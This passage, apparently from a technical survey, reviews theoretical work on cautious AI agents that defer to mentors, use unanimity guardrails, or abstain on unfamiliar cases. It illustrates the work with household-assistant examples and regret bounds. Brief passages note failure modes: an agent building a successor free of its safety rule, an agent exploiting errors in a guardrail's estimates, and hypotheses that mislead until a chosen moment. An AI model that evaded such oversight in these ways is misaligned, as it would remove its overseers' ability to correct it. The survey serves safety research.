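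The best setting of η depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If a reward one step later counts γ times as much, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that looks 16 times as far ahead therefore has half the shortfall and twice the delegations. Her proof assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to fix γ beforehand.

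### Planning for the worst probable world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extended the approach to infinite classes of hypotheses and to environments that never repeat a state. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict the agent's observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the most probable world-models, in order of posterior probability, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them.

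Suppose the household assistant can clean the floor in the usual way or with a new solvent.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of usual cleaning | Value of solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solvent works very well | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The solvent works well | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The solvent ruins the floor | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the assistant considers only the top two models, which together have a probability of 0.97. The solvent is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the assistant uses it. With β = 0.98, it must also consider the third model, and it keeps to the usual method. The models need not agree on how much a plan is worth, or even on which plan is best. The rule is the maximin criterion that Regan and Boutilier found too conservative, applied only to reasonably probable models.

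A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor and a second set of hypotheses about the mentor's behaviour. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from their posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, so a larger gap makes deferring more likely. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

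If the true environment and the true mentor policy both have positive prior weight, the agent's results eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter do not say how fast, so they give no bound on the number of requests to compare with a KWIK bound. They also prove a safety result about *unprecedented events*. For any event in a chosen complexity class, a suitable class of world-models and a high enough β make it as likely as the designer wishes that the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has already done so. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, so the guarantee can cover events nobody has thought of.

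### Copying what all the leading models would do

An agent that only has to act as a person would does not need to predict the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator with a set of hypotheses about a mentor's policy, each of which assigns a probability to every action. The imitator ranks these policies by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that policy and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the mentor.

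Suppose three leading policies describe how the owner chooses dinner.

| Policy | Fish | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last row adds up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the owner with probability 0.2. If any leading policy gave curry a probability of zero, the imitator would never order curry without asking. As long as the true policy is among the leaders, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the owner is to take it.

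The true policy stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, the expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … is at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. This is weaker than a KWIK bound, because it allows endless questions at a falling rate. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this form, yet it would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and never stop.

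The bound is large even for a small problem. With two actions, a prior weight of w = 0.01 on the true hypothesis, and α = 0.001, it is 4.8 trillion, and these settings still leave up to a ten per cent chance of losing the true hypothesis. Each step on which the imitator is at least as likely to ask as to act adds at least 1/8 to the sum, so the theorem permits up to 39 trillion such steps. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

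Their own simulation needed far fewer questions. An imitator recommends restaurants for a travel agency with three demanding clients. For each client, the agent it copies decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Only three steps in eight brought a request, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of requests. If all the policies had equal prior weight, the theorem's limit for this problem would be about 2 × 10^50.

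Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be very unlikely if the mentor always acted stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. The theorem is useful mainly for extremely unlikely events. In the example with two actions, it gives no useful bound, even for a single step, unless the mentor's probability of causing the event is smaller than one in 10 to the power of several thousand.

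### A unanimity test for harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same threshold to a *guardrail*, a check that approves or rejects actions that another system proposes. Their hypotheses are theories of how the data arise, and each theory also gives the probability that an action will cause harm. The theories can include different readings of a safety instruction, so they are closer to value hypotheses than the hypotheses of the other agents in this section.

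They describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. The committee can be sure it isn't underestimating the probability of harm only if it uses the highest estimate that any member gives. The guardrail similarly finds the leading theories and rejects an action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a limit C. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the leading theories.

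To test the idea, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the results depended heavily on α. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but got little reward. With α near 1, explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes doing worse on both safety and reward and sometimes better on both.

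For 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, which is close to zero, where the guardrail permits almost nothing. In this experiment, an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce this overcaution.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to hypotheses about environments, but their agent averages over all of them instead of selecting the most probable ones. The agent is cautious because its prior includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. As good rewards accumulate, the agent expects more of them in familiar conditions, so it believes it has little to gain and a great deal to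 lose from anything new.

If the penalty L is large enough, averaging over hypotheses gives even an unlikely one something like a veto. If the agent gives probability p to earning −L at every step from now on, its best plan is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan is −1 or lower, so it is certain to hand over once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2 per cent when L = 999.

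The universal prior attaches this penalty to novelty in general, so it does not need a list of disasters as an ordinary penalty would. Suppose the assistant has never made a payment above £1,000. The prior contains programs that match the real world until such a payment occurs and then give −L forever. No past data count against these programs, and each needs only enough extra bits to recognise a payment above £1,000. Together they therefore keep a noticeable share of the posterior, which sharply lowers the value the assistant predicts for making the payment.

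At step t the agent follows these rules.

- If the predicted value of its best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
- With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes control for (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from what mentors do.
- Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

The expected number of steps on which the predicted value is −1 or lower is at most

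(L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is about 69 million. Mentors spend more time on exploration. On the schedule in the theorem, with γ = 0.99, a mentor is still in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. If a step lasts a minute, a billion steps take 1,900 years.

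Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as the best mentor it regularly uses. For any ε above zero, the expected number of steps, out of T, on which it falls short of that mentor by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). When T is a billion, T^(2/3) is a million, but the constants are large. One term in the bound on the total squared shortfall is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term exceeds T, the largest total possible, until T passes 2 × 10^20.

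The safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program in bits. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that depends on neither the event nor the history, the agent's own plan never brings about E before a mentor has done so. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must be responsible for the first 36 occurrences. If E happens for some other reason, the agent immediately hands over to a mentor, who can shut it down. The 2020 agent has a similar guarantee, but its bound also depends on how complex the environment is.

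The event has to be simple, because each further bit in its description doubles the required L and the bound on safety handovers, and roughly quadruples the largest terms in the bound on regret. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires L to be at least 10^30, before allowing for C. Whether this covers the catastrophes people care about depends on how briefly they can be described. The description of "a payment above £1,000" may be short, but a program that recognises from camera images that somebody has been seriously hurt could be very long.

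The rule does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so the agent will not achieve an excellent result if it requires something no mentor has ever done. The mentors must never cause the dangerous event, even when they take over partway through another policy's work. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that is not bound by the rule, and that a mentor might be unable to stop this.

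### Priors that nobody can compute

Golden Handcuffs is not computable, because no program can calculate its predicted values exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that large neural networks may succeed because they approximate the kind of prior it uses, and that existing training methods might then be adaptable. Cohen and Hutter similarly count on better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning. Neither response extends the theorems to the approximation.

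A designer can make the imitator computable by restricting the class to programs that run quickly, but the class may then not contain the true hypothesis, which is the original problem of realizability. Cohen and colleagues expect some mismatch between any computational model and a real person, and name it as a main weakness of their results. They think it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if the best approximation in its class rarely caused the bad event, but they have no proof.

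Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities, so that most of the computation happens before the system is used. The stronger guarantee requires finding all the leading theories, which they note is much harder than estimating the posterior. An agent might also learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates, much as the delivery robot would favour routes that all its reward models overrate. They also propose using partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, which might avoid the need for a single hypothesis that describes everything correctly.

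### Slow convergence

Under a universal prior, each extra bit in the description of the truth halves the truth's prior weight. The number of requests grows as that weight shrinks, and the rate of growth determines how many requests are needed when the truth takes many bits to describe.

| Agent | Effect on the bound when w is halved |
|---|---|
| Kosoy (w = 1/N) | multiplies delegations by about 3 |
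| Cohen and Hutter | no rate given |
| Cohen and colleagues (α/w held fixed) | multiplies the bound by 16 |
| Ebtekar and Cohen (L = 999, γ = 0.99) | adds about 69,000 safety handovers |

Only the last of these is compatible with truths that take thousands of bits to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen obtained it by requiring less of the agent's predictions. Under a universal prior, confidence that *all* future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future grows much faster, and a discounted plan depends mostly on the near future.

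For the imitator, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long run of demonstrations. If half the probability lies with policies that confidently predict the wrong action, a single demonstration roughly doubles the weight on the true policy. Twenty such steps would raise it about a millionfold. This improvement depends on the false policies making wrong predictions early.

### Hypotheses that agree until a chosen moment

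Some false hypotheses, such as Christiano's hypothesis of a misleading simulation, make the same predictions as the truth until a particular moment and then differ. Data from before that moment cannot distinguish such a hypothesis from the truth, because the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the false hypothesis started with a higher weight, an agent that followed the single most probable hypothesis would still trust it when its predictions became wrong.

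When the leading hypotheses must agree and the truth is among them, a treacherous hypothesis can only block actions, not cause them. When it disagrees, the imitator becomes more likely to ask, and the answer tends to be evidence against that hypothesis. The drawback is that the imitator may ask many questions. Cohen and colleagues consider a class in which one policy differs from the truth only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on. Each demonstration then removes one policy and barely raises the weight of the truth. With a threshold of 4 × 10^(−32), there is room for more than 10^31 such policies, and one of them could disagree during an emergency.

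Golden Handcuffs depends on hypotheses of this type, since a program that gives −L after the first large reward also matches the truth until a chosen moment. Its theorem protects the agent only at moments that a short program can pick out, so it doesn't cover a false hypothesis that diverges from the truth at a moment with no short description.

Bengio and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the evidence eventually favours the wrong hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis counts a kitchen fire as harm, and another counts the smoke alarm going off as harm. While the alarm works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the alarm fails during a fire, the record shows no harm. Only the second hypothesis predicted that record, so the first, which is the one people meant, loses probability.

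They propose preventing the first failure. With a low enough α, both theories are very likely to stay among the most probable for as long as the alarm works. If the theory about fires also counts tampering with the alarm as harm, the guardrail can reject any action that would disable the alarm. But the guardrail checks only the agent's actions, so it would not prevent the alarm from failing because its battery ran out.

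## Abstaining when mistakes cannot be undone

The KWIK protocol assumes that abstaining does no harm and that the learner always gets an answer when it abstains. But an agent in the world may be halfway through a task when its hypotheses first disagree, so stopping could do harm, and the person it asks may be unavailable.

### Safe defaults

Suppose the household assistant is moving its owner's home insurance to a cheaper company. It cancels the old policy and then finds that the new company requires a camera in the hall. Its hypotheses disagree about the camera, so it asks, and the house is uninsured until the owner replies. If the assistant had applied first and cancelled afterwards, it could have stopped at any point with the house still insured.

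To abstain safely, an agent needs a *safe default*, an option that is open to it at any time and does no lasting harm while it waits. The delivery robot can wait safely in the shed, but not halfway across a road. So before each step it can't reverse, the agent has to check that it will still have a safe default afterwards. If it won't, it should first ask about any disagreements it can foresee among its value hypotheses.

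*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) includes a prompt that tells language-model agents to quit a task if they cannot rule out negative consequences for any action they might take next. It makes exceptions for agents that have another, definitely safe action or can safely gather more information. This advice is sensible at the start of a task, but an assistant that quits after cancelling its owner's insurance leaves the owner worse off than if it had never started.

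Help can also come after the mistake, if the mistake is small. A robot arm that has pushed an object off a table cannot retrieve it, but a person can. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot enters one anyway. The robot can learn this way only because somebody can put the object back, so the method would not work for a mistake that nobody can undo, such as a fatal crash.

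### Slow, absent and mistaken mentors

A mentor may answer too late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds its backup driver might take to respond.

There may also be no mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. If each question takes two minutes, one person can answer 240 in an eight-hour day. This would cover 48 assistants that each ask five questions a day, provided they only need answers during that person's working hours.

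Even a mentor who answers in time may be wrong. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may add bleach to a toilet containing an acidic descaler, and the owner, half asleep, says yes. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The assistant has followed the protocol, but asking again the next morning would be too late.

Waiting can also cause harm. Suppose a pipe bursts just as the owner leaves on a six-hour flight, and the water does £20 of damage a minute. The assistant could close the main valve, but this would also cut off the upstairs tenant's water, and its hypotheses disagree about whether that is acceptable. If it waits to ask the owner after the flight, the damage will reach £7,200.

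An assistant that treats waiting as harmless will wait. If it instead works out the harm of waiting under each hypothesis, it may find that it doesn't need to ask. Suppose the harm to the tenant from closing the valve ranges from nothing to the equivalent of £500, depending on the hypothesis. Closing it is still better than six hours of flooding under every hypothesis, so it passes the default test. The choice is harder if the tenant depends on a dialysis machine that needs running water. Closing the valve may then be worse than the flood under some hypotheses, in which case the assistant has no option that is safe under all of them.

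### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can always ask a mentor but must never make an irreparable mistake. In round t the agent meets a case x_t and takes an action y_t. Its payoff, μ_t(x_t, y_t), is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

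μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely is only 37 per cent, because the per-round probabilities multiply.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. A small regret is reassuring only if the mentor is safe, since an agent that perfectly copies a reckless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

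The agent never observes its payoffs, because nobody sees the probability of a disaster that did not happen. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current case. To use that answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in case x, then for any two cases x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

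where L is a constant. The mentor's advice for one case is therefore nearly as safe as the right advice in a similar case. Suppose the assistant runs a child's bath, and L is 0.001 per degree. If the owner has approved water at 37 degrees, then treating water at 37.5 degrees the same way adds at most 0.0005 to the risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. This holds even if the cases are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

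The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, which peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, but together they leave the agent with about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

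If there were a million sections, an agent that was wrong in every round would still survive with probability at least 61 per cent, because the risks would be so small. An adversary does best with many more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds.

### Few mistakes, and small ones

The guarantee becomes possible if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class with finite Littlestone dimension is simple enough whatever order the cases come in. Finite VC dimension is enough if the cases are *σ-smooth*, meaning that no group of cases is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

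The agent's algorithm has two parts.

- It gives each policy a weight, asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and lowers the weights of policies that got the answer wrong. In each round it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.
- It takes this action without asking only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise it asks.

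The first part keeps mistakes rare and the second keeps each one small. For cases described by n features, the expected total regret over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants. With one feature and a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero.

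Like the unanimity rule, this guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy is in the class. But if that assumption fails, the agent is better protected than under the unanimity rule. It still acts alone only when following advice from a similar case, so local generalization limits the harm from any single action. However, the guarantee no longer limits how many such actions it takes.

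### Heaven or hell

An owner wants more from an agent than avoiding catastrophe, and an agent's actions usually affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also seek reward in an environment they cannot restart. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other leads to a trap of the kind Kosoy studied, with low reward forever.

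Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy only in the situations the agent reaches. An agent in hell then appears to be doing well, because no action there is better than any other. The 2025 paper starts the agent and the mentor in the same place and lets each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

The algorithm again asks the mentor for help whenever a case is too far from earlier advice. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, the bound on catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function could be the probability of reaching a particular set of states. The agent must therefore reach any set of states about as often as the mentor would, so it collects nearly the same reward. This argument also requires local generalization for how actions change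 the environment.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and constants, so both approach zero per step. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Kosoy's earlier result for an agent with a mentor covers only finitely many states.

The agent has to measure perfectly how far a new case is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because approximating the class of policies takes a lot of computation.

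### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. In each round, their agent sees a case x and either commits or abstains. If it *commits*, it follows an existing policy and receives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. If it abstains, it receives 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. The reward for committing is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it differs between two cases by at most L times the distance between them. The agent also knows that committing earns a positive reward in one fully familiar case, the origin, and it measures unfamiliarity by distance from the origin.

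The unanimity rule would fail in this setting. The agent doesn't know how large the reward at the origin is, so at any other point, some reward function consistent with what it knows gives a negative value. The agent would abstain everywhere except the origin, and it would keep abstaining because it learns nothing by doing so. An agent without a mentor therefore has to take some risks to learn.

The agent still has to choose those risks carefully. Suppose a case's distance from the origin is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, and that committing earns 1 minus the distance. An agent that commits in the first round loses 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. This loss is usually small, but its expected value is infinite because the average distance is infinite.

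Liaw and Plaut prove that for every distribution with an infinite average distance, there is some reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This includes standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once. The theorem does not cover distributions with a finite average distance, for which the expected loss from one careless action is finite.

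Caution cannot help if every case is unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and every case in a run of 1,000 rounds lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time, so an agent that never commits may miss 1,000 units of reward. But committing even once might lose 999. No algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero when the cases lie this far away.

For random cases from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that succeeds.

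1. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and abstains on every case outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each.
3. It commits in a cube until its data show, with a margin for noise and for variation within the cube, that committing there is harmful. From then on it abstains in that cube.

Inside the trusted region, the agent therefore acts until it has evidence of harm, whereas the unanimity rule lets it act only after the hypotheses agree. The radius limits how much the agent can lose this way. With a million rounds and L = 1, a single mistake loses at most about 14, compared with a possible gain of 1. The policy makes sense only if the agent can later make up a loss of 14. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a long enough run can offset any loss.

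The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ here measures the noise in the rewards. The second term counts the opportunities the agent misses by abstaining outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, but the first depends heavily on the number of features. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the main factor in the regret per round to fall to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

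| Features (n) | With a mentor (2025 paper) | Without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10²² | 10¹² |

The smaller numbers on the right don't mean that an agent learns faster alone, because the guarantee without a mentor covers only independent random cases and allows mistakes that an agent with a mentor could avoid. In both columns the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features, because the agent has to gather experience throughout the space. Because of the logarithmic factor, even with one feature T has to exceed ten million before T^(2/3)(ln T)² is smaller than T.

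### Disagreement and distance

An agent can abstain when its hypotheses disagree or when a case is far from its experience. One of these rules can require abstaining in a case where the other permits acting.

| Case | Abstain if hypotheses disagree | Abstain if the case is far from experience |
|---|---|---|
| A £30.50 purchase, after the owner approved £30 and refused £40 | asks | buys |
| 1,000 deliveries along the garden path without damage, when the robot has never made more than 40 | delivers | asks |
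| The knee operation, with only h2 ("protect the owner's health") left | books it | asks |

In the first case, the owner's limit could be £30.20, so the hypotheses disagree. The new price is only 50p from one she approved, so a distance rule with a £1 threshold lets the assistant buy. This may be a mistake, but a small one if similar purchases have similar values. When the verdicts are only yes or no, the unanimity rule abstains even if the possible mistake is small.

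In the second case, every hypothesis counts each delivery as worth 1, so they all agree on the value of a thousand deliveries. If the owner's values have this form, asking her wastes her time. But if she would find a thousand deliveries a nuisance, only the distance rule prevents the mistake.

The operation shows the main advantage of the distance rule. An assistant that compared the operation with groceries and a gym membership could notice that it had never dealt with anything similar, even if it had no hypothesis about refusals.

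The distance rule assumes that the agent measures similarity correctly, instead of assuming that one of the hypotheses is right. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. The spots probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk rises sharply above 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone will treat them as similar when they are not. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description of the cases would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself, but somebody still has to supply a measure that gives the right distances.

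A cautious designer could have the assistant ask whenever either rule requires it. The assistant would ask more questions, but would act wrongly only if both rules failed on the same case. For example, suppose the owner's nephew, who is allergic to peanuts, comes to stay, and the usual biscuits now contain traces of peanut. If no hypothesis covers allergies and the distance measure leaves out ingredients, the assistant will buy the biscuits without asking.

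### Which disagreements matter

An assistant that can't ask about everything should ask first about the disagreements that could be disastrous. Irreversibility is a poor guide to which these are, because a broken vase is as irreversible as a fatal accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale between two reference values. The *baseline value*, V∅, is the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

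V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline, so η is close to zero. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary arrangement of matter. In a small example grid world from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

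Marklund and colleagues define the orthogonal value precisely by using the probability distribution with the shortest computer program among those independent of people's preferences. Their example is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player may spend a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with only air. Either would destroy the city, but neither is likely to produce the worst city the player can imagine, in which every building looks like a giant spider. They argue informally that any program short enough to qualify would have a similar result, since describing a good city takes more code.

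Their earlier work on catastrophe used a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective as the lower benchmark. They now consider this benchmark unsuitable because its value depends on what such an agent would manage to do.

The definition applies to the average performance of a way of designing agents, over everything the designer is uncertain about. It is not a rule for choosing actions, but we can adapt it by applying the scale to one plan and one value hypothesis at a time. Under hypothesis w, the share of the possible loss that plan π would cause is

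(V∅_w − V_w(π)) / (V∅_w − V⊥_w),

provided that the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal one. Doubling all the weights in a hypothesis doubles the top and the bottom, so the share stays the same. This avoids the problem of putting different hypotheses on a common scale.

In the garden example, the baseline is 0. Suppose losing the whole garden counts as 1,000 units of damage, and the assistant is also considering paving most of it to make room for more deliveries.

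| Plan | Deliveries | Damage | Value if v = −1 | Value if v = −5 | Share of possible loss if v = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 30 | 70 | −50 | 1% |
| Paving | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | −2,500 | 50% |

The hypotheses disagree about whether each plan is better than doing nothing. An assistant that asks only when some hypothesis puts the share lost above 5 per cent would ask about the paving and go ahead with the 100 deliveries. It would have to add up the effects of successive plans, because 100 plans that each cause a 1 per cent loss could together destroy the garden.

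The same scale can apply to abstaining. An assistant that stops after cancelling the insurance leaves the owner below the baseline, because she would still be insured if she had never used the assistant. It can compare that loss with the loss from accepting the camera, instead of counting the pause as zero loss.

The result depends on how much the scale covers. Marklund and colleagues have in mind the loss of what human activity has built up over history. On that scale, an unwanted knee operation or even one person's death counts for almost nothing. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. An assistant that serves one person would need separate scales for her health and her home, and its hypotheses may disagree about how to define them.
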